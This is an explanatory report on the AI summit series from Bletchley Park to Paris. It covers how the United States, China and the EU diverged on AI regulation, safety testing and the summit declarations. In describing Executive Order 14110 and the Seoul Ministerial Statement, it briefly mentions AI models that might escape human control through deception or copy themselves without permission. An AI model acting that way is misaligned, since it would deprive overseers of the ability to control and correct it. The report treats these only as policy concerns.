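# AI summits and the diverging positions of the United States, China and the European Union since 2023

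## AI summits and the positions of the three powers in 2023

An AI summit is an international meeting where governments discuss how to develop, use and control artificial intelligence, usually with AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted later ones, and Switzerland will host the next in June 2027. The governments' main topic has shifted from the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, to investment, adoption and economic development by 2026.

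Much of what the summits can achieve depends on the United States, China and the European Union. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN panel's finding that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. The EU has far less computing power, but companies that want to sell AI to its roughly 450 million residents have to follow its law. All three endorsed the same declaration at Bletchley Park, but their positions have diverged since.

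### How a summit works

The summits have no charter, fixed membership or permanent secretariat. The host government picks the guests and sets the agenda. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loose format won the attention of heads of government, since each host can shape the meeting around its own priorities, but also made results uneven from one summit to the next. *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments had named hosts through 2028 but still relied on an ad hoc secretariat.

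Guest lists differ widely between summits, and can also differ within one. Bletchley Park was closed to all but officials from 28 countries and the EU, company executives and a few civil society groups, while India opened its 2026 summit to 300,000 people, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). On the second day at Bletchley Park, a smaller group of governments met with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU as the government participants, and China is not among them.

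A summit's main product is usually a declaration in which governments state their intentions without binding themselves in law. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that only governments and bodies such as the EU endorse it. Companies make separate pledges. Bargaining over the text starts before the leaders arrive. Their personal representatives, called sherpas, typically trade amendments to a draft until no important participant objects, which leaves the declaration full of qualifiers such as "as appropriate".

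Summit hosts want many governments to sign their declarations. eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026) reported that the Indian government delayed the New Delhi declaration by a day because it had just over 70 signatories and hoped to pass 80. The declaration was eventually signed by 88 countries and international organisations, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Governments can also sign late, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after that summit.

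Signing a summit declaration creates almost no legal obligation, since no parliament ratifies it and no court enforces it. In Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, dismissed the New Delhi text as more "generic voluntary" promises.

Governments have still refused to sign summit declarations, which suggests that they see some disadvantage in signing. The United States did not sign the Paris declaration in 2025 but endorsed the New Delhi one in 2026, although its delegation head, Michael Kratsios, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI". The New Delhi text contained the words "voluntary" and "non-binding", and Brookings took the endorsement as a possible sign that the Trump administration will accept soft cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international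 bodies. One endorsement is weak evidence for this interpretation, though the interpretation is consistent with Kratsios's statement.

A signature can also help the host at home. Some critics of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had opposed inviting China to Bletchley Park, and others had thought agreement with it impossible. In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak pointed to China's endorsement as proof that both groups were wrong. Some of a summit's value also lies outside the agreed text. Many of the delegates had never met before, and in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023), then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank that took part, rated their relationships as arguably just as consequential as their commitments.

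### The summit series and the other forums

The main series has had four summits so far. The Bletchley Park summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023, focused on the risks of frontier AI. Britain and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024 and secured safety commitments from companies. At the Paris summit in February 2025, France widened the agenda to subjects such as the future of work and culture. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was the first in the Global South, and India focused it on development and the spread of AI. The fifth summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office.

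Four older forums also deal with AI, among many other matters:

- The United Nations brings together all 193 member states, which held their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026.
- The G7 is a club of seven rich democracies, with the EU at the table and China outside, and in 2023 it drafted a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers under the name Hiroshima Process.
- The G20 includes all three powers, and its leaders committed themselves in 2023 to AI that serves the good of all humanity, as *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) records.
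- APEC, the forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies, includes the United States and China but not the EU, and has an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030.

The Chinese government alone controls the World AI Conference in Shanghai, an annual trade fair and policy conference where Chinese leaders present their own proposals for international cooperation.

Velasco and colleagues point out that no existing forum in 2023 concentrated on the most capable AI systems. All three powers belonged to the G20, and the UN had the United States, China and every EU country as members, with the EU itself as an observer. The British summit did concentrate on these systems, and China attended.

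### The United States

In 2023 the US had no general law on AI, so President Joe Biden began with promises from companies. On 21 July seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also agreed to protect their model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, from theft. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists 20 governments that US officials had consulted, including France, Germany and India but not China. The promises had no legal force and, as JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI* explained, applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, which excluded products already on the market.

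Binding duties followed on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley Park summit, when Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Its central reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The rule applied to any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", defined as a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, by automating cyberattacks, or by escaping human control through deception. These companies had to give the Secretary of Commerce their training plans, details of how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They did not need permission to train or release a model.

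Until the Commerce Department set a better criterion, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The number measures the total arithmetic in a training run. Training consists of adjusting a model's parameters (its weights) over and over, and every addition or multiplication along the way is one operation. For language models engineers use a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

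Tokens are the word fragments in the training text. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, then the best-known frontier model, took around 2 × 10^25, or a fifth of the threshold. Biden's officials meant the threshold to cover the next generation of models, which Cuéllar expected to use perhaps ten times GPT-4's computing power and to arrive as early as 2024.

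The order also set a speed threshold for data centres, of 10^20 operations per second. A centre at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. The limit for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than for other models.

Computing power is a convenient trigger because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But it is a rough guide to danger, because better methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. That is one reason to treat the threshold as provisional, as Biden did.

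The order also dealt with discrimination, workers, privacy and consumer fraud, but the hardest new duties on companies concerned weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Biden also wanted American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for cyberattacks. The order committed the government to promoting AI safety with other countries, "including our competitors". President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*).

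### China

China already had binding rules on generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, by then. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued them in July 2023 after a public consultation, and they took effect on 15 August. Guarini Global's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* describes them as China's first binding regulation on generative AI.

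The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion, encourages separatism or harms the nation's image. It also includes duties on discrimination, privacy and intellectual property that are similar to those in European law.

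The strongest check is in Article 17, which requires providers whose services have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. If illegal content appears, providers must stop it, correct the model, for example by further training, and report to the authorities. Regulators can suspend a service in serious cases and have foreign services blocked. The agencies also added provisions supporting domestic innovation, including in chips, and described their approach as "equal emphasis on development and security".

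In their diplomacy, Chinese leaders stressed access to AI. President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries in China's infrastructure programme, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). China's ambassador to the UN sent the initiative to the Secretary-General five days later, as the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) shows.

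The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) has much in common with Western safety proposals of the same year. It calls for testing according to risk levels and for AI that "always remains under human control". It also makes claims that Western governments did not. It says that every country, whatever its size or social system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI, and that AI suppliers should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. It also calls for poorer countries to have more say and more help, and for governments to discuss an international institution for AI within the UN framework.

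The Global AI Governance Initiative also opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It named no country, but the US had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the restrictions the day before Xi spoke.

The initiative puts states and the UN first, but it also welcomes companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals. Its wording therefore does not support the interpretation in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that it leaves international cooperation to states alone. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, identify the role of the UN and the values that AI rules should reflect as basic disagreements between the United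 States and China.

### The European Union

The EU was still negotiating its AI Act when it attended the Bletchley Park summit. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed the act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT's release. Like product safety law, the proposal placed heavier duties on suppliers when a use of AI could do more harm to people's health, safety or rights.

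The proposal sorted uses into four tiers. The top tier covered practices the Commission wanted to ban, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. The second covered high-risk uses, including hiring, marking exams, judging credit, policing, border control and the safety parts of products like medical devices. Suppliers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks, check their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that they met the requirements before selling. The third tier required disclosure, so that people would know when they were talking to a machine or looking at a deepfake. Everything else, from spam filters to most video games, faced no new obligations.

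ChatGPT exposed a problem with the tiers, which depend on what a system is for. A general-purpose model can write a poem, screen job applicants or answer medical questions. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties directly on the developers of such models, regardless of how their customers used them. In November, near the end of the talks, the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed this. They wanted the law to regulate applications and proposed codes of conduct for the models, at first without penalties. France and Germany each had a young company to protect, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg.

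Negotiators agreed on the EU's AI Act on 8 December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models would have to document them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, with lighter duties for some open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to test them, reduce the risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 exceeded the EU threshold. Fines for the worst violations of the Act could reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the EU later postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months.

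### What each government meant by safety

The rules of 2023 had different triggers: computing power in the US, a service's public reach in China, and a system's purpose in the EU. A laboratory that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and kept it in-house would have had to report to the US government. China's generative AI rules would not have covered the model, and neither would the EU's tiers as long as nobody put it to use. A small chatbot that discussed politics with the Chinese public needed a security assessment in China. It fell far below the American threshold, and under the EU's scheme its operator would mostly have had to tell people that it was a machine. A simple program for sorting job applications was high-risk in the EU, but neither Biden's reporting rule nor China's generative AI rules covered it.

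These differences are more of emphasis than of principle. Biden's order included civil rights, the Chinese rules prohibited discrimination, and European negotiators eventually added safety tests for frontier models. This overlap was enough for a common text. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments supported safety testing for frontier AI, the protection of human rights and privacy, and help for developing countries to build their own capacity. They agreed that each country could classify risks "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

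## Bletchley Park and Seoul, 2023 to 2024

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 but did not join the other main agreements that governments reached at the first two summits and in the months after them. The United States and the EU joined all of these agreements.

| Agreement | Date | Who joined | China's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed |
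| Statement on safety testing | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and AI companies | Did not join |
| Seoul Declaration and its annex | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Did not sign |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies at first | One Chinese company signed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Attended but did not sign |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | November 2024 | 9 countries and the EU | Not a member |

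### Britain's plan and the dispute over China

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, while in Washington to meet President Biden. A week earlier, dozens of experts had compared the danger of AI to that of pandemics and nuclear weapons. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* argued that Britain was well placed to host because it ranked third in AI, behind the United States and China, and because leaving the EU let it respond faster to a changing market. Sunak wanted "likeminded allies" and companies to develop an international framework for safe AI. His officials did not say whether they would invite China.

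By August, Britain and Japan disagreed about inviting China, according to *UK and Japan spar over inviting China to global AI summit* (2023), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. American officials had doubts too. The British government settled on a partial invitation. "We're not going to invite China to every single part of the summit," Jeremy Hunt, the finance minister, said in Politico's *U.K. Chancellor Jeremy Hunt defends China's invitation to AI summit*.

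Sunak also faced opposition at home, where allegations of Chinese spying in Parliament had just become public. LBC's *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row* reported that James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed the invitation anyway. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, then asked him to cancel it. The Independent reported that she was "deeply disturbed" by the decision and accused the Chinese state of using technology to oppress millions of people. Sunak replied that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

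China accepted but left open the possibility of withdrawing at the last minute. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), a commentary from a London think tank, linked this to recently tightened American chip controls. It also argued that Chinese attendance would help Britain, since several G7 leaders were staying away. In the end Xi sent a delegation led by Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology. Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen represented the EU.

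### The Bletchley Declaration

Diplomats negotiated most of the declaration before the summit. In late October Bloomberg (2023) saw a draft that described AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", and officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. The UK government's published text expands the phrase slightly. The signatories see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models.

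The harm could be "deliberate" if people misused a model, for example to attack computer systems, or "unintentional" if developers failed to make a model act as they intended. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about disinformation that frontier AI could make worse. They said the risks were hard to predict because nobody fully understood what these models could do.

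The United States, China and 26 other countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the EU. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies in response. They also agreed that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. But the declaration set no testing standard, did not require anyone to run tests, and created no body to check compliance.

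The summit's most practical result with Chinese participation was a scientific report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, agreed to lead it, and every country at the summit promised to nominate experts. In his closing speech, Sunak compared the idea to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. Bengio's team published an interim version just before the Seoul summit.

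Wu asked for a greater role for developing countries in AI governance in his speech at the opening session, Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reported. He also presented Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to China Daily. Wu could support the British declaration and promote the Chinese proposal in the same speech because the declaration let each country choose its own rules.

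### Testing models without China

On the second day, Sunak chaired a smaller meeting about testing new models. Ten countries joined the resulting statement: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU and the companies at the meeting, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and xAI, also joined.

The participating governments and companies agreed that developers and governments should assess models for dangerous capabilities both before and after release. Each government would ensure that outside experts evaluated the frontier models developed in its country and, where it could do so safely, would share the results with other countries where the models would be used. Since almost all the participating companies were American, much of this work would fall to the United States. No Chinese developer took part, and the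 arrangement did not cover models made in China.

Sunak called this a "landmark agreement" to test models before release, but the wording in the UK government's record of the session is weaker. Participants "recognised" the importance of working together on tests, and governments would "plan" to invest in testing and share results. No company promised to delay a release until a government had finished its tests.

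Some early accounts misstated China's role. Cuéllar wrote that Britain had persuaded China, Brazil, India and Indonesia to sign a joint commitment on testing before release. None of the four is listed on the testing statement. They signed only the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions safety testing as one of developers' responsibilities.

Reuters initially reported that Chinese representatives took no part in the second day. The next day, China's technology ministry said that Wu had attended the senior meeting, although Britain had not listed him and he was missing from the group photograph. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reports that the ministry declined to explain why China had not backed the testing plan. Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, had said that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions of like-minded countries. It is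 unclear whether Britain asked China to join the statement, but Dowden's remark and Hunt's earlier one suggest that British ministers had always planned to do some of the work in a smaller group.

### The first safety institutes

Around the time of the summit, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Until then, as Sunak pointed out, only the companies developing new models had tested them for safety. The British institute's first task was to prepare its tests in time for the models companies would release in 2024. The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, began work in early 2024.

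The British institute had a far larger budget than most of those that followed. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from a Washington think tank, put it at about £50 million ($65 million) a year, compared with around $10 million for a typical institute. The more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff each, mostly technical experts. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to work closely together.

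The institutes depended on companies' cooperation. The American institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, said that all the leading frontier developers had agreed to work with it on tests. But Congress had not yet passed a law establishing the institute, and in October 2024 companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI asked Congress to pass one. The EU had given the institutes' role to its AI Office, which also enforces parts of the AI Act. CSIS found that no other member of the later network had such a regulatory role.

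### The Seoul Declaration

The Seoul summit was smaller than the first. Leaders met online on 21 May 2024 and ministers met in person the next day. The South Korean government added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* said there was some merit in the criticism that the broader agenda diluted what had made Bletchley Park unusual. It also reported that the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting.

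The EU and the same ten countries that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley Park signed the leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) names the signatories in its first paragraph, and China is not among them.

The leaders in Seoul promised to "protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". The Bletchley Declaration had mentioned human rights but not democracy. The leaders also supported the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima Process, which China had no part in drafting. This wording would have been awkward for the Chinese government, but China was not invited to the leaders' session, so its missing signature does not mean that it refused to sign.

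In an annex, the same eleven signatories agreed to connect their safety institutes. The annex, published by the UK government as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), refers to the testing session at Bletchley Park. The signatories hoped to make their testing methods compatible and listed possible forms of cooperation, such as sharing information about models and creating tests together.

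### The ministers' statement

Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which is more specific about danger than the Bletchley Declaration. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would become severe without safeguards. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which reprints the Seoul texts, describes two kinds of risk: a model might give meaningful help to non-state groups trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers wanted to have proposals ready for discussion before the Paris summit.

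China did not sign this statement either, although its delegation attended the meeting. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists every signatory and adds that China "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety". British officials did not say why China had not signed.

A country's absence from the Seoul list can have many causes. Brazil and Ireland, like China, had signed at Bletchley Park and are not on the list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. China's absence is more informative because its officials took part in the discussion but its government did not sign. Language about democracy is an unlikely reason, since the ministers' statement does not contain the phrase "democratic values" and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed it. One guess is that the Chinese government objected to the central role of the safety institutes, which were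 mostly Western-led, and another is that it objected to the idea of common thresholds.

### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day in Seoul. Most were American, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others came from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. More organisations had joined by February 2025.

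Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would handle severe risks, before the Paris summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, sets out the procedure that a framework should contain:

1. The company assesses the risks of a model before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
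2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and gives concrete examples.
3. It monitors how close the model is to those thresholds.
4. If the model reaches a threshold, the company adds safeguards and goes ahead only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold.
5. If no safeguards can achieve this, the company will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

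For example, a company might decide that it could not tolerate a model that enabled an untrained person to make a biological weapon. If tests showed that a new model came close to this, the company could train it to refuse requests for such help and protect the model's weights from theft. It would then test the model again, and if people could still get the dangerous help, it would have to hold the model back.

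The last promise went further than anything governments had accepted for themselves. But the companies set their own thresholds and judged whether they had crossed them. They could change their approach if they publicly explained why, and could withhold details that were dangerous or commercially sensitive. Bengio welcomed the commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them.

The Chinese signatory was Zhipu AI, a developer of large language models. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, called it "imperative" to develop strong safety measures for advanced AI. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* includes praise for the commitments from several Chinese experts. Zhipu signed voluntarily, and its signature did not commit the Chinese government. Larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were not among the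 original sixteen signatories.

### The network of safety institutes

The network of AI safety institutes held its founding meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which became the first chair. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) noted that Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement of intent but were represented only through the EU. Some members did not yet have their own safety institute.

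Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had already led a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, covering its general academic knowledge, its tendency to make things up, and its abilities in different languages. Small differences in testing method could change the results, according to NIST's fact sheet on the meeting (2024). Two governments could therefore test the same model and reach different conclusions, which is a practical reason to develop methods together. The members also agreed on common principles for risk assessment, and governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content.

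American officials saw the network partly as a way to lead. CSIS had argued that the network would let the United States influence safety practices that would mainly affect American companies, including the EU's rules for frontier models. At the same meeting, the US government announced that its safety institute and its defence, energy and intelligence agencies would form a task force to test models for national security risks. One aim was to prevent "adversaries" from misusing American technology, and that aim would have made it hard to share detailed test results with China.

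### How much consensus there was

Much of the coverage of the Bletchley Park summit presented it as a consensus. Headlines focused on the feat of getting China, the EU and the United States to sign the same text, as *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) observed. The signatories did agree that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that scientists from many countries should study the risk.

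The agreement did not extend to testing. Eight of the ten countries that joined the testing statement in November 2023 founded the network a year later with the EU and Kenya. China was outside this group from the beginning, so it did not leave a common effort in 2024. The clearest change that year was that China did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul, a broad text open to countries well beyond the Western allies.

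China still took part in wider discussions. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly, where China has a vote, adopted a resolution on safe AI by consensus. Biden and Xi had already opened a separate channel for talks on AI.

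## The Paris summit, February 2025

The third summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump began his second term. France and India co-chaired it. China, India and the EU signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain did not, although all five had signed the Bletchley Declaration fifteen months earlier.

### Why France called it an "action" summit

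The French government chose the name "AI Action Summit" well before Trump's election. Anne Bouverot, the engineer whom President Emmanuel Macron had put in charge of the event, was already using it in July 2024. She wanted action beyond "commitments", according to Washington AI Network's *Anne Bouverot, President Macron’s Special Envoy for AI, calls for action* (2024). Companies had made their safety commitments in Seoul two months earlier.

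Safety became part of one of the summit's five themes, "trusted AI". The French government's call for projects listed the others as AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. France also received more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had capped its summit at 100 people. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* argues that the size made consensus harder but helped France attract investors.

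Energy was on the agenda partly because France had electricity to sell. Macron adapted Trump's slogan for oil and gas, "drill, baby, drill", to "plug, baby, plug". Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, told investors that France, which gets most of its power from nuclear plants, had exported 90 terawatt-hours in the previous year and had found 35 sites for data centres. A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year uses nearly 9 terawatt-hours, so France's exports could supply about ten.

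Open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, appealed to governments that did not want to depend on a few American companies. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Bouverot had also proposed a foundation for public-interest AI. Its planned budget was €2.5 billion over five years, according to a statement at a hearing in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament.

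### Vice President Vance's speech

Vice President JD Vance spoke on the second day, in his first speech abroad since taking office. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. He argued that restricting AI now would paralyse a very promising technology and unfairly help the companies already in the lead. He announced four aims: to keep American AI the world's "gold standard", to avoid excessive regulation, to keep AI free from ideological bias, and to use it to create jobs for American workers.

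Vance wanted other countries as partners, but on American terms. He said the United States had every part of the AI "stack", from chip design to applications, and that the most powerful systems would continue to come from there. He asked for international rules that help companies create AI rather than "strangle" it, and he urged Europeans in particular to be more optimistic.

He then cited reports that some foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on US technology firms, and said America "cannot and will not accept that". He said the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, made companies police "so-called misinformation". He also said the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, burdened small firms with endless legal costs, and that some had blocked European users to avoid it. He did not mention the AI Act by name.

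Vance also questioned the motives behind safety rules, saying that the people who demand regulation most aggressively often already dominate the market and that politicians should ask whom a rule benefits. This argument has some force against the GDPR, which covers small companies too. It fits the main rules for frontier AI less well, because Biden's reporting rule and the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk both started at amounts of computing power that only the richest developers could afford.

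As examples of ideological bias, Vance cited American image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and First World War soldiers as women. He said the administration would ensure that AI developed in America was free from such bias and never restricted citizens' free speech. He did not say who would decide whether a model was biased.

Vance then warned that some authoritarian states had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, censorship and propaganda, and said that the United States would protect its chips and models from them. He compared cheap AI to the subsidised security cameras and 5G equipment that such governments had exported. He said that partnership with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China, but nearly all listeners must have understood that he meant it.

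At the end of his speech, Vance compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, which he had once held. He thought both were dangerous in the wrong hands and useful for liberty in the right ones. Safety concerns would not all "go out the window", he added, "but focus matters". He spoke at length about the danger of misuse by hostile governments. He did not discuss unintentional harm, which the Bletchley Declaration had also warned of and which can happen even when a model is in the right hands.

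### The Paris statement and its signatories

The text that the United States refused to sign was the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". Its signatories wanted to:

- make AI more accessible, to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries
- keep AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- encourage innovation and avoid the concentration of the market in a few companies
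- steer AI's effects on jobs in a good direction
- make AI environmentally sustainable
- coordinate its international governance better

CSIS found few concrete actions behind these aims. The signatories agreed to launch a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They also agreed to do more work on AI's environmental impact, but made no substantial commitments on it. "Safe" was one of seven adjectives they used to describe the AI they wanted, and they did not repeat the Bletchley Declaration's warning of catastrophic harm.

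About 60 countries and regional organisations signed the declaration, roughly twice as many as at Bletchley Park. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green give 57 in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, CSIS gives 61, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64, including Australia, Singapore, the Vatican and the African Union Commission. Late signatures are one likely reason for the difference. The French presidency had said they were possible, according to Deccan Herald's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*.

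### Why the United States and Britain refused

The US government gave no official reason for not signing the summit's declaration. CSIS reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. That is plausible, since Trump was then cutting diversity programmes and had just announced the country's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement, and the declaration's title included the words "inclusive" and "sustainable".

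Britain publicly explained why it did not sign, and its reasons differed from those reported for the United States. A government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain agreed with much of the text but found that it offered too little "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Britain signed other agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it did not share the reported American objection to environmental language.

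LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) quotes the prime minister's office denying that it had followed Washington: "This isn't about the US." Five months later Twycross (2025), a British minister, gave the House of Lords the same explanation in a letter. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the text that the government would disagree with. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

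The official reason is at least consistent with Britain's decision, within days, to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The British government may still have considered its relations with Trump, who was imposing tariffs on steel that week, but its public statements neither prove nor rule this out.

### The investment announcements

Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI over the coming years. Stargardter, a Reuters reporter, listed the main pledges:

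| Investor | Pledge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Up to €50 billion | A data-centre campus |
| Brookfield (Canada) | €20 billion | AI projects |
| Fluidstack | €10 billion at first | A supercomputer |
| Amazon | €6 billion by 2031 | Cloud infrastructure |
| Digital Realty | Up to €6 billion | Data centres in Paris and Marseille |
| Apollo | $5 billion at first | Energy for AI |

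The Emirates and Brookfield could together provide almost two thirds of the total. Amazon had already announced part of its investment in May 2024. Macron told investors that the sum was in proportion to recent American announcements. The obvious comparison was Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project Trump had presented in January. The United States has about five times as many people as France, so the two figures are similar per person.

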